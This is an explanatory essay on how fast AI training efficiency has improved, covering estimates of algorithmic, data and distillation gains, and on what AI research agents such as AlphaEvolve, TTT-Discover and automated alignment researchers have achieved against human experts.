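Every year, developers need several times less training computation to reach a given level of ability, but the exact factor is uncertain. In a February 2026 review, Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected estimates whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess is about ten times a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year for algorithms and lists the growth of training data separately.

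Most estimates rely on records of released models. One method is to pick a benchmark score, find the model that had reached it with the least training computation by each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. Few models reach any particular score, so a single release can distort the result. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training computation. At that pace, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

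Other researchers fit one statistical model to all releases at once. Ho and co-workers did this in 2024 for the pretraining of language models between 2012 and 2023, and found an improvement of about three times a year. Methods of this kind tend to assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. According to Ho, correcting this could make the growth rate in one of his papers up to nine times slower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates of efficiency at a fixed task and arrives at about 2.5 times a year, but the sources disagree by a factor of ten. (The estimates of r divide this growth by the growth of research effort, so they are too high if some of the growth has another cause.)

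An efficiency gain of ten times a year would also be hard to explain. At that rate, efficiency would have grown about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' algorithms look fairly similar. Ho suggests that developers may have gained more from better data than from better algorithms, and that a few algorithms may have become more valuable as training runs grew.

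### Innovations that help large models most

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, replacing modern components with older ones one at a time, and measured how much more computation the models needed to predict text equally well. Most of the modern components cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an older type of network called the LSTM to the Transformer that language models use today, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so their benefits partly overlap. Including published estimates for improvements they didn't test still left the total gain below 100-fold.

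They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, from 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 30 million. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each type of network, the loss L fell with the training computation C according to

L = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

where 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as computation grows. If an LSTM uses computation C, setting the two losses equal gives the factor that a Transformer saves:

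saving ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

The saving almost doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. It is roughly sevenfold at 10^16 arithmetic operations and about 350-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the typical scale of notable models in 2023. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so later changes to the Transformer help by a similar factor at every size.

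The other innovation that depends strongly on scale is a better way of dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. Under a rule that Kaplan and others published in 2020, a developer with ten times the computation would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale, if developers followed the first rule and then the second.

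All the innovations whose effect does not depend on scale contributed another factor of 2.6. The product is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of it.

These figures depend on a very long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stop at about 10^17 operations, five orders of magnitude below the scale of interest. Making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes a total of more than 20,000 for an extrapolation to about 10^23 operations, a figure that apparently comes from an earlier version of the paper. The finding that two innovations dominate is more robust than either total, since it held in every variation of the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

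If they are right, much of what forecasters count as a steady flow of new ideas came from building larger models with old ones. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes imagines that developers switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the scale of training. Their algorithms would seem to improve every year when measured against LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of ever larger models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. A reader of Byrnes's post doubts that the 2024 estimate has this flaw, because its data include models of different sizes from the same period, but acknowledges that size and release date are closely correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate.

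Forethought compares the total gain of 21,400 with a gain of only 155 at a constant 10^18 operations. Most of the smaller gain came from the switch to the Transformer. Even the figure of 155 may overstate how much progress was possible without more computation. The largest innovation that Gundlach and colleagues treat as independent of scale is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. They credit it with a factor of 2. Forethought cites two other studies that put the gain at 7 and 20 and find that it grows with scale.

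*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), however, suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large training runs because the runs were getting larger. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different algorithms and found more of them. The historical record doesn't show whether this is true, because computation grew throughout the period.

### Better data

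Ho attributes the best argument for data as a source of progress to Beren Millidge, who also drew the distinction between direct and amortized optimizers. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages. They now process the text heavily, choose mixtures that suit the tasks they care about, and add synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than a billion dollars in revenue in 2025.

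Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, directly compared the gains from newer text and newer training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent, since adding them up explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the reductions in computation overlap considerably. Changing both text and recipe reduced computation by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, compared with 44 if the separate reductions are multiplied.

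The 2019 collection contained about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection draws on a scrape of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select text that is likely to improve a model. Researchers learn which text helps by training models on different selections and measuring the results, so most of this improvement is a discovery gain. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, points out that automated researchers could run such tests too. But most of the collections come from the same web archive, and repeated selection from a fixed stock must eventually stop producing improvements.

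It is unclear how much of the factor of 12 applies to frontier models. Developers have to choose text carefully for a small model because it can store little, but a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that the developer of a large model has to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank with scale until unfiltered text worked best. The recipes' factor of 3.7 may be too low for large models, because many of the changes prevent failures that appear only in long runs on many chips.

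The result also depends on how researchers measure ability. The 2024 estimate of threefold progress a year was based on how well models predict text. Byrnes argues that better training data improves this only slightly, although it can greatly improve benchmark scores. Data therefore explains fast progress on benchmarks better than it explains the 2024 estimate.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a 2026 post by Gundlach, examines a public competition to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on fixed data as fast as possible. The records suggest that algorithms became about 1.6 times more efficient each year, and changes in data raise this to about 2.2. Gundlach doubts that all of the difference comes from better text. OpenAI apparently trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times over, whereas later copies were trained on a larger collection once. Better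 text without that change might have saved only a factor of 2 to 4. Learning to repeat the text less often is a discovery about training, though it looks like a gain from data.

### What made GPT-2 600 times cheaper

Byrnes divides progress in language models into five categories. The first is better learning algorithms, such as new network designs. Byrnes guesses that these algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. The second is methods that let a model handle long texts, which Byrnes considers important but can't quantify. The third is optimization for particular chips and training setups, and the fourth is better data, including distillation. The fifth is changes that give models new uses, such as training them with human feedback or teaching them to reason at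 length and work with images.

A reader objected that the last category also includes efficiency gains, since a small model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training computation. These models also use much more computation per answer, so the gain partly reflects a shift of computation from training to use.

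Optimization has a limit, because a chip can't do useful work more than 100% of the time. Published figures for large training runs put this share at 30% in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in 2024. In the competition that Gundlach analyses, nearly all the savings since 2024 came from needing fewer operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 came from running them faster.

Byrnes suspects that developers sometimes count optimization twice. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. When the company buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the share falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold improvement in software, although the larger cluster is only as efficient as the old one was. A forecaster who multiplies this improvement by the growth in chips counts the same progress twice. Byrnes thinks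 this may partly explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, while Amodei does.

To check the five categories, Byrnes compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Seven years later, nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

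600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimization) × 8 (better data)

Excluding hardware, the factor is 100, or about 1.9 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 45% of that, learning algorithms for 35% and optimization for 20%. Byrnes guessed these shares to fit the total, so they show that the explanation is possible but don't confirm it. The rate of 1.9 roughly agrees with Gundlach's 2.2 times a year, which also includes data but comes from a different comparison. Both are well below Ho's ten times a year, but they describe small models and leave out most of what developers have gained from reasoning training and distillation.

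### Sorting the gains

The table sorts these components by where the gain came from. The sizes come from different years, scales and measures of ability, so multiplying them would not give a meaningful total.

| Component | Estimated gain | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | About 7× at 10^16 operations, 350× at 10^22 | One discovery, then larger scale |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× at 10^22 operations | One discovery, then larger scale |
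| Other changes to networks and training | 2.6× (2012 to 2023) | Discovery |
| Selection of web text | 12× at 10^19 operations (2019 to 2025) | Discovery, from a limited stock |
| Optimization for particular chips | 2.5× (GPT-2 to nanochat) | Discovery, with a ceiling |
| Text and tasks from paid experts | Unknown | Bought human knowledge |
| Reasoning training | About 10× on some benchmarks | Amortization and derivation |
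| Distillation | Perhaps most of a yearly threefold fall in the cost of use | Amortization |
| Synthetic data | Unknown | Mixed |

The Chinchilla correction shows how scale and discovery can depend on each other. According to Byrnes, the correction came late partly because the mistake mattered little until training runs were huge, and partly because researchers needed many large runs to find it.

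Gains from expert data fit the definition of discovery gains because the data brings in information from outside the system. But a chemist who writes out a solution for a developer supplies knowledge that people already had, and no AI system discovers it. Forecasters who credit such gains to AI research would be assuming that automated researchers can obtain the same kind of knowledge. These researchers might run their own experiments, derive the answers, or keep paying chemists, and these methods differ in cost and speed.

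Synthetic data is harder to classify because one example can combine several sources. Suppose a large model writes ten solutions to a programming problem, a test suite rejects eight, and a small model trains on the other two. The solutions pass on knowledge that the large model got from human text, which is amortization. The test results may add something that neither model could reliably judge alone. As with kernels, a test of correctness contributes derivation, and a timing on a real chip contributes discovery. A developer could estimate the test suite's share by comparing a small model trained on all ten solutions with one trained on only the two that passed. No published decomposition does this, and Patel and Han did not test synthetic data.

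### The frontier and the models catching up

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) distinguishes two things that people call algorithmic progress. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better software, at a given amount of computation. Catch-up progress is how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less computation. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, scores and estimates of training computation. To measure frontier progress, researchers would have to know how well old methods would have worked with today's computation, and usually nobody has tested this.

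Efficiency gains can differ enormously between frontier models and models of modest ability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. At the frontier, training computation grew about 5,000-fold, while progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation. They attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to scale. However, the computation needed for a modest score on a test of general knowledge fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. The analysis leaves out reasoning models, whose gains depend less on the size of the main training run. It also relies on rough outside estimates of the size of some proprietary models, but the pattern remains when those models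 are excluded.

Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025, including reasoning models, and measured how fast the minimum training computation fell at each level of a combined benchmark score. The median decline was a factor of 16 a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was about 60. Rates for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000. Scher's overall estimate for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

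One critic argued that the result came mainly from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, which later developers could easily beat. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and the critic withdrew that claim. The other objections are harder to answer. Newer developers may train specifically for the benchmarks, or test questions may appear in the training text. Reasoning models also need more computation per answer, which a comparison of training computation leaves out. The critic still expected the computation needed to match one recent DeepSeek model to fall by a factor of about 13 in a year. Catch-up therefore seems much faster than the usual figure of three times a year, even if 60 is too high.

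Distillation is one reason software progress looks faster than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer weights, and its training took 3% as much computation. Ho notes that researchers typically count only the small model's training, which makes this a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, so the two models together took 103% of the computation used for BERT alone. A laboratory whose best model took 10^25 operations to train can distill it into a model of similar ability that takes less computation, but this doesn't give the laboratory a way to train a better model with another 10^25 operations.

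Mertens and colleagues report a 50-fold fall in training computation from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and training what was left to imitate the original. The estimate of Minitron 4B's training computation includes the imitation but not the training of the original, so part of the 50-fold fall comes from leaving out computation that Nvidia had already used.

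The same problem may affect simple-looking comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training computation as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a standard knowledge test, from which Ho infers a gain of two to five times a year. A reader of Scher's post thinks OpenAI may have used a larger model to produce the training data. If so, the comparison omits that model's computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from many benchmarks, cautions that distillation and synthetic data may heavily influence its results.

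Distillation is unlikely to explain all past software progress. Ho points out that some studies find extremely fast progress even when they try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

### How long distillation keeps paying

The cost of using a model has also fallen. For models with public weights, the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions has fallen about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Byrnes proposes distillation as the main cause, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

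A reader objected that inventing distillation should help only once. The first distilled models are much better than other small models, but after that, small models should improve only as fast as the large ones they learn from, unless the distillation method itself gets better.

Byrnes replied with an example in which one developer distils Anthropic's Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion weights, and another later distils the better Opus 4.5 into a model with 40 billion. The second teacher is so much better that the two small models may get the same benchmark scores, although the 40-billion-weight model costs much less to run. The cost of a given score can therefore keep falling even if the method of distillation doesn't improve.

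The invention of distillation was a one-time gain, but distillation keeps lowering the cost of a given score as long as the teacher models improve. If the teachers stopped improving, developers could still close the rest of the amortization gap, but after that the cost would fall only through other kinds of progress. According to Mertens and colleagues, the best models improved between 2022 and early 2025 mainly because developers trained them with far more computation. Part of the threefold yearly fall in the cost of use may therefore have depended on larger training runs, even though it appears in the statistics as software progress.

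## What AI research agents have found so far

An AI research agent is a language model inside a program that lets it write code, run experiments and read the results without a person directing each step. By late 2026 such agents had improved a good deal of AI software. Specialists already knew nearly all the techniques the agents used, but usually nobody knew whether a technique would help a particular system until an agent tried it.

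Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes one of the first agents to improve its own developer's systems. Two Gemini models, one fast and one more capable, propose changes to programs in a database, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. The best versions become starting points for further changes. The agent found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made one kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster. Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, so the kernel must have taken up about a twentieth of it. AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

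These savings are valuable for a company of Google's size but small compared with normal software progress. If efficiency triples every year, it improves by 1% about every three days.

Google DeepMind also tried the agent on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One result was a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices with fewer multiplications than a method from 1969. That improvement is derivation, because whether it works depends only on the rules of arithmetic. The kernel and the scheduling rule are discovery gains, since their value depends on how Google's chips and workloads behave.

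*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a simpler example, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project of March 2026. An agent edited the training code of a small language model, trained the model for about five minutes on one chip, and checked whether the result had improved. Over two days it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. Many adjusted the settings of the optimizer, the rule that updates a model's weights during training. Some only changed the random seed, which is unlikely to help other models.

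TTT-Discover goes further by training the model on the problem it is trying to solve. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, gave an openly available model 50 rounds of 512 attempts at each problem, at a cost of about $500. After every round they adjusted the model's weights to favour the best attempts, and started many new attempts from good earlier ones. One problem was to speed up TriMul, a kernel used by the protein-structure program AlphaFold. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the agent's kernel took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the fastest human entry in a public competition. On the older A100 chip, the agent's kernel took less than half as long as the best human one, although the researchers had timed kernels only on the H100 during training.

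Yuksekgonul and colleagues also gave the original model the same 25,600 attempts without any training. Its best TriMul kernel took 5,390 microseconds on the H100, more than four times as long as the trained model's best. Some of the difference may come from reusing good attempts rather than from the new weights. The two models were much closer on a number theory problem, where the original model beat AlphaEvolve's record without training. TTT-Discover did not beat the best human kernel in a second competition.

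The organisers of the TriMul competition found that the agent's strategy resembled the best human solutions but was better executed. The agent combined several operations into one, so the chip read and wrote memory less often. Most human entrants had done this only for the simpler operations.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun is a public competition to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible. Because contributors publish the code for every record, outsiders can compare what people and agents have added. In an April study, METR (2026) examined the first 77 records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

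Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7. Substantial adaptations of existing techniques contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun contributed 1.6, or about 14% of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. The best-known invention is Muon, an optimizer that human contributors introduced in October 2024. It reduced the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and developers later used it for models thousands of times larger, including Kimi K2. Inventions became more common once contributors had used up the obvious techniques from elsewhere, accounting for one of the first 20 records and a third of the rest.

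Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. In one, the agent replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%, and in another it merged two operations on the chip, for about 0.9%. A third agent noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rates none of the four as a deep idea. But a random sample of recent human records would look much the same, so these four don't show that agents are less inventive than people. The records also omit how much the human partners steered the agents and how many attempts failed.

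### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty propose a model of why agents can improve software that experts have already optimized and still not replace the experts. They picture the possible improvements as apples on a tree. People pick slowly but can reach every apple. Agents pick quickly, but only up to a certain height. If h is the share of apples within an agent's reach, the share left on the tree is

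h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people can. (The original uses λ for the reach, but λ already has another meaning in the growth equation.)

The table shows what happens if agents can reach 60% of the apples and work five times as fast as people (h = 0.6, r_A = 5, r_H = 1).

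| Effort | Apples left |
|---|---|
| One unit of agent | 40.4% |
| Two units of agent | 40.0% |
| One unit of human | 36.8% |
| One unit of agent, then one of human | 14.9% |
| Two units of human | 13.5% |
| 0.36 units of agent, then 1.64 of human | 9.7% |

The first unit of agent effort does nearly as well as a unit of human effort, but the second achieves almost nothing. An agent that can do one person's work for a week is therefore not the same as an agent that can do a second week's work, or two agents that can replace two people. The best plan is to pay for agents until another dollar spent on them picks no more apples than a dollar spent on people, and then to switch. Setting the two marginal returns equal gives the switching point:

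x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[h · (r_A − r_H) / ((1 − h) · r_H)] = 0.2 × ln 6 ≈ 0.36

After the switch, people pick the same fraction of the remaining apples per unit of effort as they would have without agents. The agents have moved research forward once, whereas in the standard growth equation better AI permanently speeds it up.

In this example, an agent is ahead of a person with the same budget up to about 0.9 units, and behind after that. In July 2026, METR (2026) named this crossing point the expenditure horizon and measured it on the speedrun. Two leading contributors estimated how long their records had taken, which suggested that a 1% speedup requires about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR then had six models start from a record set in March, with budgets of up to $10,000 each for model use and experiments.

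GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedup that held up when METR timed their programs again. The best results were speedups of about 1.5% from Opus 4.8 and 1% from GPT-5.5, which gave expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a person could get a 1% speedup for $1,000, they would be only $120 and $160. The competition's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer liked one change by GPT-5.5, which had studied its timing logs and rebuilt the code that loads the training data.

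The results broadly match the model's prediction of fast early gains followed by little progress, although the newer agents slowed down gradually and kept finding small improvements after spending thousands of dollars. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar experience with software engineering (SWE) and AI research tasks. On an AI research task that people had already optimized well, an agent made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and just over a week. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at finding ideas and choosing between them.

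### Jumps, and how they could feed themselves

A new agent that can reach higher will find apples that its predecessor could not. Suppose one unit of agent effort and one of human effort have left 14.9% of the apples, and a new agent can reach 70% of the tree instead of 60%. It quickly reduces the remainder to 11.0%, then stops making progress, as the old agent did. The apple-picking model therefore predicts a jump in progress with each generation of agents and ordinary human progress in between. Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look smoother in practice because developers release models often, human discoveries create new openings for agents, and AI also helps people with their own research.

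The jumps could become self-sustaining if picking apples makes the next agent taller, as it should when the tree stands for AI research itself. Suppose each extra apple raises the next agent's reach by b, and let f be the number of apples per unit of height just above the present agent. An agent that reaches higher by a small amount d picks f·d new apples, which raise the next agent's reach by b·f·d. Each rise is larger than the last if

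b · f > 1

If b·f is 1.2, a first rise of one point leads to rises of 1.2, 1.44 and so on, as long as the apples stay equally dense. If it is 0.8, the rises shrink and add up to only five points. If people have already picked a share p of the apples at that height, the agent finds only the rest, so the condition becomes b·f·(1 − p) > 1, which is harder to meet.

Nobody has measured b or f for AI research, and Cunningham and Shetty call this part of the model a proof of concept. The model also assumes that progress depends only on thinking, and it leaves out the cost of experiments. But it shows that a forecaster needs to know more than the level of software, A, to predict what agents will do next, because two laboratories with equally efficient software may have very different numbers of low apples left.

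The same was true of the two imaginary laboratories, one of which had little left to distil. Low-hanging fruit and amortization gains both run out quickly, but they are different. An improvement is low-hanging fruit if an agent can find it, even if finding it takes new measurements. The autoresearch agent could propose all 700 changes, but it had to train a model with each one to learn which 20 would help. Those gains contain information from outside the system, so they are discovery gains, even though an expert could have suggested most of the changes.

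Once its agents have made the easy discoveries, a laboratory can't make further progress just by searching longer, as it might with distillation. It needs a better model or a person with a new idea, and then more experiments to find out what works.

### Newer agents against human experts

The best models of late 2026 use experiments more efficiently than many human experts. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight research tasks, such as choosing text for pretraining a small model, each with a limit of 40 hours on one chip. The model or person being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate model wrote the code. The best human attempt used 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary.

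This efficiency did not come from inventions. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model search the literature and classify 540 final submissions from 18 models. It found many that tuned a known method or combined several, and some that changed a component, but none that contained a new one. A search of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs found no inventions either. Of the human submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined known parts, 8% changed a part, and none contained a new one. A budget of 40 hours on one chip probably leaves little room for invention by humans or models.

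The computing efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Evidently, the speed at which agents reach an expert's result is improving faster than their ability to surpass it. The apple-picking model would predict this if new AI models pick faster but do not reach much higher. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, so that models had to judge their own progress, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half. With so few tasks, this drop could be due to chance.

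Agents can also find good methods for making models safer, again mainly by testing variants of known ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five Claude agents to fix ten problems in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents surveyed the literature, proposed training methods and tested each with about half an hour of training on one chip. They could see each other's results but not the test questions, and they could not use a stronger model's answers as training data. The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents had not targeted and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

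For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing a method for one of these problems, covering seven in all. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also selected from about 150, so some of its lead may be luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

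The agents' methods for each problem were very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique from 2023. An AI judge scored the novelty of the winning methods at 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, close to the 36 and 41 it gave the human ideas. When Chen and colleagues made agents discard any idea the judge rated too familiar, the scores rose to 64 and 66. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more novel method worked much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy.

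In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples. This is a small version of the loop in which one AI system improves the next, but people chose the ten failures and how to measure them.

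Many research questions lack good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when people struggle to judge research, its results can look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Agents' success on problems with good tests is therefore weak evidence about how they would do on the rest of alignment research.

### Choosing what to try

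Anthropic tested how well its models choose the next step in a research project. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher was about to follow an unhelpful direction, showed a model everything up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another model, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's choice with the researcher's. It rated the model's choice as better in 51% of cases for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

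Anthropic selected moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so that result does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates hold for Mythos Preview, it would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers chose badly at more than about two thirds of the moments compared.

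Models have improved far more at reaching a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program, and the average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person gets a 4-fold speedup in four to eight hours. In another project, agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves with correct answers, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

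Researchers can also test a model's judgement by asking it about other people's proposals. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, does this for AI safety research and scores models by how well they agree with experts. The experts could be wrong about which proposals would work. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this problem by measuring actual results.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals, written by six models using only literature available in 2025, with papers from 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and general methods as the human researchers, but rarely the same specific approach. When experts rated proposals without knowing who had written them, those that resembled no human paper did worst. This suggests that the unusual proposals were generally not good ideas that people had overlooked.

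### Whether public discoveries have sped up

If agents were already making important discoveries at scale, records of new discoveries should be rising faster than before. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) gathered every data series its authors could find and looked for a change in pace around the start of 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the authors warn that some mistakes probably remain.

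The clearest change is in reports of security flaws in software.

| Software | Flaws reported in all of 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) |

Records link AI to 15 of the 36 flaws in cURL, a program for transferring data, and METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 in the encryption software OpenSSL. The share of flaws linked to AI is 11% for Firefox and 1.3% for Microsoft, although some reports may not mention AI use. The most severe flaws and those that attackers use have increased less than other flaws, though attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

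The pace of mathematics has probably increased, but it is hard to measure. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but submission counts don't measure quality. METR also counted solutions to problems on well-known lists and found three that researchers had solved with AI that year, including the Jacobian conjecture. It considers this only weak evidence of an acceleration.

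METR found no clear acceleration in optimization, the area closest to AI research. It tracked the nanoGPT speedrun, a similar competition for image recognition, text compression, two measures of progress on a common class of planning problems, the chess program Stockfish, and the theoretical speed of matrix multiplication. AI had set records only in the first two. By August, the speedrun had five records credited to AI, which accounted for a fairly small share of its progress. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no measurable contribution from AI. METR finds this puzzling because TTT-Discover set several records for a few hundred dollars each.

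One possible explanation is that people have spent much more on AI searches for security flaws than on optimization. Another is that the tasks differ in difficulty. A program's code determines whether it has a flaw, just as axioms determine whether a theorem is true, so an agent can make a lot of progress on either by computation alone. Finding faster training methods usually requires measurements. But this difference doesn't explain the lack of progress on the theoretical speed of matrix multiplication, which is also pure mathematics, or on Stockfish, where tests take little compute.

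Public records would also not show an acceleration inside AI companies. Companies have good reason to keep more efficient training methods secret, and Anthropic limits how much the public version of its Fable 5 model can help with developing frontier language models. Companies can also take a long time to announce a discovery. Google had been using AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for more than a year before it told the public.

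## Experiments as the source of new information

To find out whether a new training method works, someone has to train a model with it. AI can supply the idea and write the code, but the run still takes chips and time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a released model, while final training runs took only 10%. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power.

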